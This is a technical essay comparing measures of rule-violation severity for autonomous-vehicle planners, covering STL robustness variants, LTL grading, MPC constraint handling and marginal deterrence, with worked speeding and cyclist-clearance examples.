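The choice of measure matters in Halder and colleagues' case of the broken-down vehicle. Two of their trajectories make similar progress and cross the lane boundary by the same maximum distance, but only one returns to the lane. The lane rule says that the car always stays within the left and right boundaries, so the rule's space robustness is the worst margin along the trajectory, which is the same for both. With this measure, the lane rule gives a planner no basis for preferring the trajectory that returns.

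Their answer is a measure they call *space-left-time robustness*. It keeps the standard smallest and largest values, and changes only the number that goes into them at each moment. If $p_k$ is the margin at step $k$, the new number is

$$\operatorname{sgn}(p_k)\,\max_{\tau}\left(\frac{w\,\tau}{K} + |p_{k+\tau}|\right)$$

Here $\operatorname{sgn}(p_k)$ is 1 if the car obeys the rule at step $k$ and −1 if not, $K$ is the number of steps in the plan, $w$ is a weight, and $\tau$ runs over the steps for which the sign stays the same as at step $k$. For a violation, the software starts at the first step where the car breaks the rule, adds a penalty for each further step to the size of the violation at that step, and keeps the largest sum.

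The weight $w$ is the amount added to the score when a violation lasts the whole plan. Halder and colleagues set it to 15 in a plan of 15 steps, each 0.2 seconds long, so every extra step adds 1. For the lane rule, whose margin is in metres, another 0.2 seconds outside the lane therefore adds as much as another metre of intrusion. If two excursions are both 1.5 metres deep throughout, and one lasts 6 samples and the other 12, they score $5 + 1.5 = 6.5$ and $11 + 1.5 = 12.5$, so the planner chooses the shorter one.

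That setting makes the score depend heavily on duration. A car that hangs 10 centimetres over the line for 10 samples scores 9.1, while a car that goes 1.5 metres over it for 2 samples scores 2.5. With $w=1.5$, the scores would be 1.0 and 1.6, and the shallow excursion would be the less severe violation. The same weight applies to all the rules, although the margin is in metres for one rule and in units of speed for another, so the trade-off between size and duration also varies with the rule.

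The formula in the paper's table of definitions appears to lack the absolute-value bars around $p$. Without them, the formula would subtract the size of a violation from its duration. An excursion of 6 samples would score 4.5 if it were 0.5 metres deep and 3.5 if it were 1.5 metres deep, so going further out of the lane would improve the score. A violation lasting one sample would get a positive robustness, which should mean that the car obeyed the rule. This conflicts with the paper's description of the measure as the maximum sum of the space and time robustness, and with its claim that the measure is sound and reverse sound. Both statements hold with the bars in place, so the omission is probably a notation error.

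The table below applies these measures to the four drives, assuming each lasts a minute. For space-left-time, each second of an unbroken violation adds 1 km/h. The scores measure violation, so lower is better.

| Robustness measure | A | B | C | D | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space (km/h) | 30 | 5 | 2 | 8 | C |
| Left time (s) | 2 | 10 | 40 | 1 | D |
| Duration (share of the drive) | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.08 | A |
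| Duration-severity (km/h) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 0.67 | D |
| Generalised mean, $\nu=2$ (km/h) | 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 | C |
| Space-left-time | 32 | 15 | 42 | 9 | D |

Under space-left-time, C is best if a second counts as less than 0.1 km/h, B if it counts as between 0.1 and about 0.33 km/h, and D if it counts as more. A is never best, because D's longest burst is both shorter and smaller than A's. D benefits here, as it does under time robustness, because both measures use only one burst.

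The new measure handles the drive that duration × peak got wrong, with 1 second at 80 km/h followed by 40 seconds at 51. At the same charge, that drive scores 42, the larger of $1+30$ and $41+1$, while the car that held 79 km/h for 41 seconds scores 70. Because the charge and the excess have to come from the same moment, a brief spike does not raise the score of the mild stretch after it.

### The objection to averaging

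Duration-severity and the generalised mean would also separate the two lane excursions, since the car that stays out longer has the larger average. Halder and colleagues accept that averages work for simple rules but object to using them for rules with several parts, because the logic uses the same operation for "always" and "and". Replacing the minimum with an average over time therefore also averages across the parts of the rule.

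Halder and colleagues give the example of a rule with two parts joined by "and". The car badly breaks one part, with a robustness of −100, and narrowly obeys the other, with 0.1. With $\nu=1$, the formula counts the obeyed part as zero and gives −50 for the whole rule, while the standard minimum gives −100. They say that the −50 severely underrepresents the violation and obscures which part caused it.

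Averaging shrinks a violation more as the number of parts grows. If the car obeyed nine parts and broke one by 100, the average would be −10. Their rule against collisions joins one part for every other road user, so under an average, a crash would count as a smaller violation in heavy traffic than on an empty road. The average over pedestrians in Xiao and colleagues' clearance metric has the same weakness. A larger power $\nu$ reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. With $\nu=2$, the value Halder and colleagues use in their experiments, the two-part example would give about −71.

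But the objection applies only to using one operation for both jobs. An engineer could average over time within each part and then take the minimum across the parts. Space-left-time robustness also separates the two jobs, by including time in the margin and leaving "and" unchanged. A reason to prefer it to the modified average would have to come from how the two behave, which the paper's experiments only partly address.

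### The comparison of eleven measures

Halder and colleagues compare eleven measures: space robustness, the three versions of time robustness, duration, duration-severity, the smoothed minimum, the arithmetic-geometric mean, an earlier paper's measure that they label "new", the generalised mean, and their own.

They first draw 21 trajectories by hand at each of two moments in the overtaking example and score all of them on the lane rule. They want a measure to give different numbers to different manoeuvres.

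- Space robustness fails at the later moment. The 11 trajectories that steer back towards the lane all get the same value, presumably because the car is already as far out as it will go, and no plan can undo that.
- Combined time robustness does worse. At the earlier moment it gives one value to the seven trajectories that stay in the lane. At the later moment it separates only three of the 21, the ones that bring the car completely back.
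- The smoothed minimum gives nine trajectories almost identical values at the later moment.
- The generalised mean, duration-severity and space-left-time robustness separate the trajectories well at both moments.

The researchers leave the other five measures out of the plot because three behave like combined time robustness and two like the generalised mean. By their own criterion, their measure is therefore one of several that work. The criterion is also modest, since a measure could give 21 trajectories 21 different numbers and still rank them poorly.

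In the second experiment, the planner controls a car at a simulated junction from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving scenarios. An ambulance approaches from behind and the car has to move aside. The planner plans 3 seconds ahead, executes the first 0.2 seconds and plans again, 70 times in all. With combined time robustness, the car leaves the road and fails to return, while with the other measures shown it moves aside and comes back. Under space-left-time robustness, the lane score drops steeply in the first 2 seconds and stays positive after about 9 seconds. Under space robustness, the score remains negative after the car leaves the lane, presumably because the car came most of the way back but part of it stayed over the line.

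Halder and colleagues conclude that pure space and pure time measures don't suit their planner. Their evidence is one scenario with one set of weights, in which the averages did about as well as the new measure.

The third comparison, on 1,750 CommonRoad scenarios, measures only computing time. Scoring one trajectory on the lane rule takes 1.64 microseconds with the new measure and 0.87 with space robustness. A full planning step takes 377 milliseconds with the new measure and 355 with space robustness, a gap smaller than the variation between scenarios. The researchers do not compare driving quality across these scenarios because it depends heavily on the settings and the rules. All their tests are simulations, and they plan to validate the approach on real vehicles.

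### Logics without built-in numbers

STL produces a number because its statements contain measured quantities. Linear temporal logic (LTL), an older language that engineers often use to plan robot missions, contains only statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the car is in its lane". A planner that uses LTL therefore needs another way to calculate degrees of violation.

Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, attach a reward to each rule. A trajectory earns the reward only if it satisfies the rule completely, and the planner looks for the trajectory with the highest total. This planner therefore does not measure how long a violation lasts, although Wongpiromsarn describes earlier temporal-logic planners as doing so.

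Their motivating example is a car that leaves its lane to overtake a parked vehicle. They call the violation temporary, but under this scoring a car that never returns to its lane loses no more of the lane reward than one that returns.

All-or-nothing scoring makes priorities easy to set. With three rules, rewards of 4, 2 and 1 guarantee that the most important rule counts for more than the other two combined, so the highest total always follows the order of priority. When violations have continuous degrees, no set of weights can guarantee this in general.

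Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2018), in *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, get degrees out of the logic itself. If a system cannot satisfy "always $\varphi$", where $\varphi$ is some condition, they ask which weaker version of the rule it still satisfies. There are four grades:

| What holds | Grade |
|---|---|
| $\varphi$ always holds | (1, 1, 1) |
| $\varphi$ fails at first or now and then, but from some point on it always holds | (0, 1, 1) |
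| $\varphi$ keeps failing, but it also keeps becoming true again | (0, 0, 1) |
| None of these | (0, 0, 0) |

One example is a museum robot that should never enter the staff office but must repeatedly visit a special exhibition, and the key to that exhibition is in the office. A robot that enters the office once to fetch the key gets the second-highest grade, and one that keeps returning to the office gets the third-highest. The grades apply to whole strategies, and a strategy gets a grade only if every run it might produce earns that grade.

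On an endless road, this grading separates the two cars in Halder and colleagues' lane example without any numerical measurement. The car that returns to its lane for good gets (0, 1, 1), and the car that never returns gets (0, 0, 0). But a 3-second excursion and a 3-hour one get the same grade if the car then returns for good. All four speeding drives also get the same grade if the cars obey the limit from then on. The definitions assume that the run never ends, so they are of little use for a finished recording or a 3-second plan, in which every violation happens a finite number of times.

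For several rules of equal importance, Dimitrova and colleagues add up the grades position by position and compare the sums, starting with the weakest version. Suppose the robot should never enter an occupied passage and never enter the library, but can only get through by one or the other. A robot that alternates breaks each rule repeatedly but keeps going back to obeying it, and scores (2, 0, 0). A robot that always takes the library route always obeys the passage rule and never obeys the library rule, and scores (1, 1, 1). The alternating robot ranks higher, but it would rank lower if the comparison started with the strictest version. Dimitrova and colleagues say that the right choice usually depends on the application.

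*A Science of CPS Robustness*, a presentation on a related logic, uses five truth values, one for true and four for different degrees of false. It focuses on conditional promises, such as "if other drivers obey the rules, the car will too." In ordinary logic, this promise counts as kept as soon as another driver breaks a rule, whatever the car then does. The goal is a logic in which a small breach of the assumption permits only a small breach of the promise.

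Dimitrova and colleagues also let users supply their own weaker versions of a rule, which makes the grading more useful for driving. An engineer could weaken "always at or below 50 km/h" into two versions, "never above 50 for more than 5 seconds at a stretch" and "always at or below 60". Drive A satisfies only the first version, B and C satisfy only the second, and D satisfies both.

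## Which measures favour short, severe violations and which favour long, mild ones?

Those two weakened rules tolerate different kinds of speeding. "Never above 50 for more than 5 seconds at a stretch" permits a short burst at any speed, and "always at or below 60" permits mild speeding for hours. A violation metric also tolerates one kind more than the other, usually without anyone having chosen this. If the metric scores each moment and adds up the scores over time, which kind it tolerates more depends on how the penalty grows with the excess over the limit.

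### Gaining a fixed distance

Suppose the speed limit is 50 km/h, and a driver has one minute to get 100 metres further along the road than the limit would allow. The ground the car gains is its integrated excess, so every plan that gains exactly 100 metres has the same integrated excess. (This assumes that the car never drops below 50, which would lose ground.)

Let $e(t)$ be the excess, $G$ the distance to gain, $T$ the time available and $\varphi(e)$ the penalty per second at excess $e$, with $\varphi(0)=0$. A planner that wants the lowest score has to solve

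$$\min \int_0^T \varphi(e(t))\,dt \quad \text{subject to} \quad \int_0^T e(t)\,dt = G$$

Whether a measure favours short, severe violations or long, mild ones depends on the penalty per metre gained. In one second at an excess of $e$ metres per second, the car gains $e$ metres and incurs a penalty of $\varphi(e)$, so the penalty per metre is $\varphi(e)/e$. The plan with the lowest total penalty gains every metre at the excess where this ratio is lowest.

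- If the penalty curve is concave, each extra km/h adds no more than the one before, and the price per metre falls as the excess rises. The best plan is a burst at the highest speed the car can reach. Duration is the extreme case, because its penalty is the same at every speed above the limit.
- If the curve is convex, each extra km/h adds more than the one before, and the price rises with the excess. The best plan spreads the gain thinly over all the time available.
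- If the curve is a straight line through zero, every metre costs the same and all plans tie.

The algebra is short. Let $E$ be the highest excess the car can reach. A concave curve never falls below the straight line from zero to its value at $E$, so $\varphi(e) \ge \frac{e}{E}\varphi(E)$, and therefore

$$\int_0^T \varphi(e)\,dt \;\ge\; \frac{\varphi(E)}{E}\int_0^T e\,dt \;=\; \frac{G}{E}\,\varphi(E)$$

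The right-hand side is the score for driving at the maximum excess for $G/E$ seconds, so no plan beats the burst. For a convex curve, Jensen's inequality says that the average penalty is at least the penalty at the average excess:

$$\int_0^T \varphi(e)\,dt \;\ge\; T\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{G}{T}\right)$$

Here the right-hand side is the score for holding one constant excess the whole time.

A car at 80 km/h gains 8.33 metres every second on a car at 50 km/h, so it takes 12 seconds to gain 100 metres. At 56 km/h it gains 1.67 metres every second and takes a minute to gain the same distance.

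| Measure | 12 s at 80 km/h | 60 s at 56 km/h | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration (s) | 12 | 60 | 80 km/h |
| Integrated excess, $p=0.5$ | 34.6 | 77.5 | 80 km/h |
| Integrated excess (m) | 100 | 100 | tie |
| Duration × peak (m) | 100 | 100 | tie |
| Integrated squared excess (m²/s) | 833 | 167 | 56 km/h |
| Peak (km/h) | 30 | 6 | 56 km/h |

For a power $p$, the two scores differ by a factor of $5^{p-1}$, because one excess is five times the other. With $p=2$ the factor is 5, and with $p=1.1$ it is only 1.17. But the best plan switches abruptly, from the slowest speed that meets the deadline at $p=1.1$ to the fastest speed the car can manage at $p=0.9$.

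Duration × peak gives the same score to every plan that gains the same distance at a constant speed, including these two. A plan that gains that distance with a varying excess scores worse.

### When the gain is not fixed

The tie under integrated excess holds only if the driver needs a fixed gain over the *limit*. In an overtaking manoeuvre the gain is over another vehicle, and the answer then depends on how fast that vehicle is going. Suppose the limit is still 50 km/h and the car has to gain 60 metres on the vehicle ahead. The integrated excess, in km/h·s, is:

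| Speed of the other vehicle | Pass at 60 km/h | Pass at 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 108 | 162 |
| 50 km/h | 216 | 216 |
| 55 km/h | 432 | 259 |

Where the limit is 50 km/h, a car passing a van doing 40 can go 10 km/h faster than the van without speeding, and a slower pass makes more use of that margin. If the van is doing 55, the car must exceed the limit by 5 km/h just to keep up, so a slow pass adds a lot to the measured violation. The same measure therefore favours a milder violation when the car passes the slow van and a more severe one when it passes the speeding van.

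Squaring the excess limits this but doesn't remove it. When the car overtakes the vehicle doing 55 km/h, its integrated squared excess is lowest if it passes at 60 km/h, exactly twice as far over the limit as the other vehicle. At lower speeds, the longer passing time outweighs the smaller excess.

An engineer may also want a measure that favours a moderate violation over both a short, severe one and a long, mild one, which requires a penalty with two parts. Suppose each second over the limit adds 100 points plus the square of the excess in km/h. The penalty per metre gained is then lowest at 10 km/h over, because the fixed part adds up over the long time that a small excess takes, and the squared part grows quickly at large excesses. To gain the 100 metres, the car drives at 60 km/h for 36 seconds and scores 7,200. The plan at 56 km/h scores 8,160 and the plan at 80 km/h scores 12,000.

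The space-left-time measure from Halder and colleagues is another compromise, in which the weight $w$ sets how much a longer violation adds to the score. The speeding example suggests that a suitable weight depends on how much distance the car has to gain, although Halder and colleagues call tuning straightforward because only the range of the rule's margin needs considering. For one unbroken stretch at a constant excess $e$, the score is roughly $e$ plus a penalty $c$ for each second. The excess that minimises it is $\sqrt{cG}$, where $G$ is the distance to gain in km/h·s. With a limit of 50 km/h and 100 metres (360 km/h·s) to gain, a penalty of 0.1 km/h per second gives a best speed of 56 km/h, a penalty of 1 gives 69, and a penalty of 2.5 gives 80. With a penalty of 1 and 400 metres to gain, the best speed rises to 88. An engineer who tuned the weight on short manoeuvres would therefore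 get more severe speeding on long ones.

### Passing a cyclist

With clearance rules, the driver's speed usually affects how long a violation lasts but not how big it is. Suppose a car passes a cyclist stopped at the kerb, and for 20 metres of road it is 0.5 metres closer than the rule allows.

| Measure | At 5 m/s | At 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Duration (s) | 4 | 2 |
| Peak shortfall (m) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
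| Shortfall integrated over time (m·s) | 2 | 1 |
| Shortfall integrated over distance (m²) | 10 | 10 |
| Kinetic energy of a 1,500 kg car (kJ) | 19 | 75 |

Passing a cyclist twice as fast halves the duration of the violation and the integrated shortfall in clearance, but quadruples the energy the car would bring to a collision. The score still halves under a convex penalty, such as the square of the shortfall, because the shortfall is 0.5 metres at either speed and only the time changes. A planner that minimises any of these time integrals can therefore lower its score by accelerating past the cyclist.

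Integrating over distance removes the incentive to drive faster. The car covers $v$ metres each second, so driving faster shortens the violation but gives each second proportionally more weight, and the two effects cancel. The result, 10 square metres, is the area of road that the car should have left free but didn't. Because the metric doesn't depend on speed, it doesn't reward a driver for slowing down either.

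The distance integral also ignores time the car spends stopped. If traffic holds the car beside the cyclist for 30 seconds, the time integral rises by 15 m·s and the distance integral doesn't rise. That may be fair for a car stopped next to a cyclist, but it would be a poor way to score a car blocking a junction, where all the harm comes from how long the car stays there.

For speeding, the same change of variable breaks the tie. With $L$ as the speed limit, the excess integrated over distance is

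$$\int e\,dx = \int e\,(L+e)\,dt = L\,G + \int e^2\,dt$$

Integrating the excess speed over distance gives a constant plus the squared excess integrated over time. This measure therefore favours the long, mild violation, which scores 1,556 m²/s at 56 km/h, over the short burst, which scores 2,222 m²/s at 80 km/h. An engineer who logs the excess at every metre of road instead of every tenth of a second has made the penalty convex, perhaps without noticing. Counting only the metres driven over the limit favours the burst, which covers 267 metres against 933 for the mild plan.

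### A required distance that grows with speed

A clearance rule can also take account of speed directly. Take the made-up constants from the pedestrian example, so that the rule requires 1 metre plus 0.1 metres for every m/s of speed. The car now has to leave 1.5 metres at 5 m/s and 2 metres at 10 m/s. Over the same 20 metres of road, the shortfall integrated over time, in m·s, depends on the gap that the car actually leaves:

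| Actual gap | At 5 m/s | At 10 m/s | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1.2 | 1.6 | 5 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 2.0 | 2.0 | tie |
| 0.8 m | 2.8 | 2.4 | 10 m/s |

Slowing down lowers the score if the car leaves more than 1 metre, the fixed part of the required distance. If the car leaves less, speeding up lowers it, so the incentive is wrong in the closest passes, where it matters most.

Several changes to the measure make the slower pass score better. Integrating the shortfall over distance does so at any gap, and for the 0.8 metre gap it gives 14 m² at 5 m/s and 24 m² at 10 m/s. Scoring only the worst moment, as Xiao and colleagues do for pedestrians, also works because the shortfall itself grows with speed. Squaring the shortfall before integrating over time works for most speeds. At the 0.8 metre gap, the best speed under this measure is 2 m/s, and going slower makes the score worse because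 the pass takes so long.

The shortfall is a proxy for danger. Xiao and colleagues note that a car that always obeys its clearance rules cannot collide, but breaking one does not necessarily cause a collision. The formula assumes how much more dangerous a close pass becomes with speed, but the actual relationship has to be established from data.

### Leaving the lane

When a car goes round a parked van, how far it has to cross the line depends mostly on the car's width, how far the van sticks out and the clearance needed. Only the length of the excursion can vary, so there is no trade-off between a short, severe violation and a long, mild one. Returning sooner reduces duration, integrated excess and integrated squared excess but leaves the peak unchanged, which is why Halder and colleagues' two excursions of equal depth tied on peak.

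The choice between time and distance still matters. Suppose the car is over the line for the 20 metres it drives alongside the van, plus a total of 4 seconds while steering out and back. At 5 m/s it is out of its lane for 8 seconds and 40 metres. At 10 m/s it is out for 6 seconds and 60 metres, because it covers more road while steering. A planner that minimises time out of the lane therefore drives faster than one that minimises distance.

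Measuring a violation in seconds seems better if the hazard is an oncoming car, since the chance of meeting one grows with the time spent in its path. Metres make more sense if the hazards are fixed along the road, such as driveways and parked cars whose doors might open.

### Control engineers and infeasible limits

Chemical plant engineers faced this trade-off decades ago. Many use model predictive control, in which a computer forecasts how the plant will behave, picks the sequence of inputs with the best forecast, applies the first input and then forecasts again. The inputs have hard limits, because a valve cannot open more than fully. The limits on outputs, such as temperature, are often only desired ranges, and the controller needs a rule for breaking them when it cannot keep an output in range.

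Rawlings (1999), in *Tutorial*, compares two controllers dealing with the same infeasible situation in a small simulated system. The controller that minimises how long the output is out of range lets it go a long way out, while the one that minimises the peak violation leaves it out of range for a long time. Rawlings says that in many plants a controller can reduce the size and duration of a violation together. The two goals conflict in systems with an inverse response, where the output first moves the wrong way when the controller tries to correct it. Controller design can't remove this conflict, because it is a property of the system.

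As a toy example, suppose a knob controls an output that always equals twice the knob's previous setting minus its current one. If the knob stays at 1.5, the output is 1.5. The output's limit is 1, so the knob has to come down to 1, but every reduction raises the output for one step.

- Turning the knob straight to 1 gives outputs of 2 and then 1. The output is over the limit for one step, by 1.
- Turning it to 1.4, then 1.2, then 1 gives outputs of 1.6, 1.6, 1.4 and then 1. The output is over for three steps, by at most 0.6.

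The integrated excess is 1 for the quick correction and 1.6 for the gradual one, so here a plain sum favours the quick correction. The sum of squares is 1 for the quick correction and 0.88 for the gradual one, which narrowly favours the gradual one. Long vehicles face a similar trade-off. When a bus steers away from a wall, its tail first swings towards the wall, so a sharp turn causes a brief, deep intrusion and a gentle turn causes a longer, shallower one.

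Rawlings plots the best achievable combinations of size and duration as a curve, one for each starting state. A point above the curve is wasteful, since a better plan would reduce the size, the duration or both. The user has to choose a point on the curve. For the driver who has to gain 100 metres, the curve is peak × duration = 360 km/h·s, and the plans at 80 and 56 km/h are both on it.

Scokaert and Rawlings, also in 1999, proposed ways of picking a point. According to Afonso and Galvão's *Infeasibility Handling in Constrained MPC*, one was to minimise the time in violation first and the peak second, which avoids needlessly large peaks. Another was to penalise the sum of squared violations instead of the peak, which shortens the violation. Both fit the earlier result. Penalising squares favours spreading a violation over time, but less strongly than penalising the peak does, because a longer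 violation still adds to the sum.

Afonso and Galvão describe a simple procedure for the minimal-time approach. The controller drops the limits on the plant's state, solves the problem, and finds when the solution returns within them. It then requires the limits to hold from one step earlier, solves again, and repeats until no solution exists. The last solution found has the shortest violation.

Afonso and Galvão test this on a simulated object that moves without friction. It starts at position 1.5, where the allowed range is −0.5 to 0.5, and its speed and acceleration also have limits. The minimal-time controller starts braking earlier and satisfies all the limits sooner than one that penalises squared violations. The comparison is thin evidence for either approach because it uses only one setting of the penalty weights, which they chose only for illustration. The largest position error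 is also at the start under both controllers, so the position data show the benefit of quick recovery but not how much it can increase the peak violation.

### Repeated planning

Favouring mild violations can keep a car from finishing its manoeuvre if the planner keeps replanning. Suppose the driver who has to gain 100 metres uses a planner that always looks 60 seconds ahead and requires only that the car make up the remaining distance by the end of that window. A planner that minimises the peak or the squared excess starts at 56 km/h. A second later it has slightly less distance to gain and a fresh 60 seconds, so it slows down a little. After a minute the car has gained only 63 metres, and it never quite reaches 100. A planner that favours a short burst avoids this problem because its best plan is always to go as fast as possible until the car has gained the full distance. A fixed deadline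 also solves the problem.

A related difficulty arises in process control. *Handling State and Output Constraints in MPC Using Time-dependent Weights* studies plants with an inverse response, where the controller's forecast can differ from the outcome after repeated replanning. Varying the penalty weights along the forecast brought forecast and outcome together in both example plants. The improvement was much greater when the penalty was on the worst violation. In the driving example, a planner that penalised excess more heavily late in the window would favour finishing sooner.

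Rawlings accepts that a controller may break output limits temporarily, but not that it should aim for a resting state that breaks them permanently. If no acceptable resting state exists, he would have the system report a problem. For a car, the equivalent might be a schedule it can meet only by driving at 56 all day. A convex metric would give each minute of that a modest score, but the right response is to change the schedule.

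### Limits on violations

An engineer can also cap violations instead of penalising them. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility and Optimality of Real-Time Optimization Schemes* (2013) deals with industrial processes that a computer adjusts step by step, and lets the engineer set both the largest violation allowed at any step and the largest total over all steps. In the speeding example, if the excess were capped at 10 km/h, a planner that minimises duration would drive at 60 km/h for 36 seconds instead of 80 for 12. A cap on the total would limit the distance the car can gain by speeding.

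*Stochastic MPC framework for controlling the average constraint violation* (Korda, Gondhalekar and colleagues, 2013) caps the average violation over time and can give older violations less weight. The engineer chooses the function that scores each violation. This function plays the same role as $\varphi$, and its shape determines which violations gain the most from a given allowance. Suppose the speed limit is 50 km/h. If the function counts seconds over the limit, an allowance of 12 seconds gains 100 metres at 80 km/h and only 20 metres at 56 km/h. If it squares the excess speed, an allowance of 167 m²/s gains 20 metres at 80 km/h and 100 metres at 56 km/h.

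### The case for a burst and the case for a spread

A short, severe violation is better than a long, mild one when the danger comes from being in the wrong place and builds up with time. Suppose a driver overtakes just before a bend, and oncoming cars appear at random about once a minute. The chance of meeting one is about 8% if the car spends 5 seconds in the oncoming lane and 22% if it spends 15. The same applies to blocking a junction or a level crossing, where the driver should get out of the way. A metric with a convex penalty on speed would discourage the acceleration that makes these manoeuvres safer.

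The argument for judging long, mild violations less harshly is that a small excess barely reduces other people's safety margins. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h, 17 from 56 and 35 from 80. A pedestrian who judges a gap by assuming that drivers keep to a 50 km/h limit will usually survive an error of 3 metres, but may not survive one of 21.

But the spread also exposes people for five times as long, which the braking figures alone leave out. Multiplying the extra braking distance by the time spent at each speed gives about 258 metre-seconds for the burst and 210 for the spread. By this measure the spread is better by about a fifth, whereas squared excess makes it better by a factor of five. The difference is smaller because, at these speeds, most of the extra braking distance is proportional to the excess and a smaller part to its square, so the result is closer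 to the linear case than to the quadratic one. Someone who thinks that harm grows more steeply than braking distance would want a more convex penalty.

In an overtaking manoeuvre, both arguments apply, but to different rules. If a car must gain 60 metres on a van travelling at 40 km/h, passing takes 10.8 seconds at 60 km/h and 5.4 seconds at 80 km/h. If the rule about the oncoming lane ranks above the speed limit and measures duration, the car accelerates as hard as it can, however steeply the speed metric rises. If the speed limit ranks higher and has a finely graded convex metric, the car passes as slowly as the gap in traffic allows. When the lane rule ranks higher, the speed metric can limit the car's speed only if the lane metric gives 5 and 8 seconds the same score, or if the engineer merges the two scores.

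## Which measures leave some violations unpunished?

If a lane metric gives 5 and 8 seconds in the oncoming lane the same score, the extra three seconds go unpunished. When violating a rule slightly more or slightly longer adds nothing to the score, the rule stops influencing the car, and its behavior depends on other considerations such as journey time. An engineer may want this, as in the overtaking case, but usually it is a side effect of a formula chosen for other reasons.

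Suppose a car has driven at 70 km/h for 10 seconds where the limit is 50. The table shows how much its score rises if it then drives at 65 km/h for another second, and how much higher its score would be if it had driven those 10 seconds at 75 instead of 70.

| Measure | One more second, at 65 km/h | 75 km/h instead of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Episodes | 0 | 0 |
| Duration (s) | 1 | 0 |
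| Peak (km/h) | 0 | 5 |
| Integrated excess (km/h·s) | 15 | 50 |
| Duration × peak (km/h·s) | 20 | 50 |
| Integrated squared excess ((km/h)²·s) | 225 | 2,250 |

When a measure assigns zero penalty to an additional violation, it gives the car no reason to avoid it. Economists have studied the same problem in criminal penalties. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) pointed out that a thief who loses his hand for taking five dollars may as well take 5,000. If minor assault and murder both carry the death penalty, the law gives an attacker no reason to stop short of murder. Such a law lacks marginal deterrence, an extra penalty for each step up in severity. According to a post on the Freakonomics blog, the idea appears in Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), which warns against punishing theft as severely as murder.

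American courts give longer sentences for more serious crimes. *Marginal deterrence at work* (Crinò, Immordino and Piccolo, 2019) reports that the average sentence for first-degree murder is 30 times as long as the one for attempted trespassing against property. The evidence that this grading changes what criminals do is weaker. The paper finds that states with high crime rates in the late 1990s later became harsher on the most severe crimes and more lenient on the least severe, and that crime then fell faster there than elsewhere. But states picked for unusually high crime would tend to see a faster fall anyway, and the study mainly tests how lawmakers set penalties.

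A planner fits the theory better than a thief does, because it compares scores exactly and its violations are always detected. But the theory assumes that a larger violation brings some gain. A late car has reason to violate a rule further when doing so adds no penalty, while a car that is ahead of schedule on an empty road has little reason to.

### Flat scores and past peaks

A 0-or-1 score adds no penalty for anything after the first breach, as with the first version of the 45 km/h rule. Halder and colleagues score collisions this way in their driving tests, although they note that other choices are possible. If every available plan includes a collision, hitting something at 10 km/h scores the same as hitting it at 60 km/h, and the next rule down, making way for ambulances, decides between them. Their design limits the harm this can cause by switching to a separate fail-safe manoeuvre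 when a safety check rejects the plan. The kinetic-energy score that Censi and colleagues suggested would penalise the faster collision more, but it would require estimating an impact speed for every candidate plan.

For speeding, an engineer can combine a fixed penalty with a graded one, say 10 points for any breach plus 1 point per second for each km/h over the limit. If the limit is 50 km/h, one second at 51 then adds 11 points, and a minute at 90 adds 2,410. But the fixed penalty may make a car brake hard to avoid reaching 51.

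A peak score doesn't penalize any violation smaller than the past peak. A car that reaches 70 km/h once to pass a lorry can then drive at 69 for the next hour without worsening its score. Replanning doesn't necessarily help. If the car is at 70 now and each new plan includes the present moment, every plan has a peak of at least 70 whether the car brakes or not, so the score never gives it a reason to slow down. Leaving the present moment out of the score does give it a reason, but the best plan is then to brake as hard as possible, because that makes the remaining peak as low as possible.

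Two gentler repairs combine the peak with the integrated excess. The first adds a hundredth of the integrated excess to the peak. Thirty seconds at 69 km/h then adds 5.7 points, which seems reasonable next to a peak of 20, but an hour adds 684, and the peak hardly matters. The second uses the integrated excess only to break ties. This needs no weight, but it has no effect unless the peaks are exactly equal. A car that peaks at 69.9 km/h and holds 69 for an hour still ranks better than one that touches 70 for two seconds and then obeys the limit.

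### Small breaches under a squared penalty

A squared penalty is steep for large violations but flat at the limit, so even a small gain can justify a small violation. Suppose a car gains 1 point in saved time for each unit of excess $e$, and the penalty is $2e^2$. The penalty grows at a rate of $4e$, which is less than the gain of 1 until $e$ reaches 0.25, so the car exceeds the limit by 0.25. A linear penalty of $2e$ always grows faster than the gain, so the car stays within the limit.

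Raising the weight on the squared excess shrinks the violation but doesn't eliminate it. The best excess is 0.025 with $20e^2$ and 0.0025 with $200e^2$. The higher weight also raises the penalty for an excess of 3, from 18 with $2e^2$ to 1,800 with $200e^2$, which would outweigh any other rule in the same sum.

The linear penalty has the opposite weakness. It works only while its slope exceeds the gain, and if the gain rises to 3, the best excess jumps from zero to as much as the car can manage. Halving the weight to 1 would leave the car indifferent between obeying and any violation, however large. Stigler made a similar observation about the law, where doubling or halving an otherwise sensible schedule of penalties distorts the deterrence of small crimes. Adding the two penalties avoids both problems:

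| Gain per unit of excess | Penalty $2e^2$ | Penalty $2e$ | Penalty $2e+2e^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | as much as possible | 0.25 |

The engineer then must set two weights, and still needs a rough idea of how large the gain can get. The penalty also has a kink at the limit, which some search methods handle badly.

These problems arise when an engineer adds scores together. Xiao and colleagues did this in their search, so a slightly smoother drive could make up for a slightly slower one. The problems don't arise in a strict lexicographic comparison, where no gain on a lower rule can offset a breach of a higher one.

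Their final scores take a root, which restores a penalty for the first small breach but not for later ones. Suppose a car passes two pedestrians, with the made-up constants from the pedestrian example. If it passes one 8 centimetres too close and gives the other full room, it scores 0.0113. If it has already passed the other 80 centimetres too close, the same 8 centimetres add only 0.0006, about a twentieth as much.

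### Tolerances

A tolerance deliberately leaves small violations unpunished, usually because measurements are noisy. If a car drives at exactly the 50 km/h limit and its speed readings have a standard deviation of 1 km/h, about half the readings are over the limit. Noise alone adds about 24 km/h·s of integrated excess every minute. Ignoring the first 3 km/h of excess removes nearly all of this.

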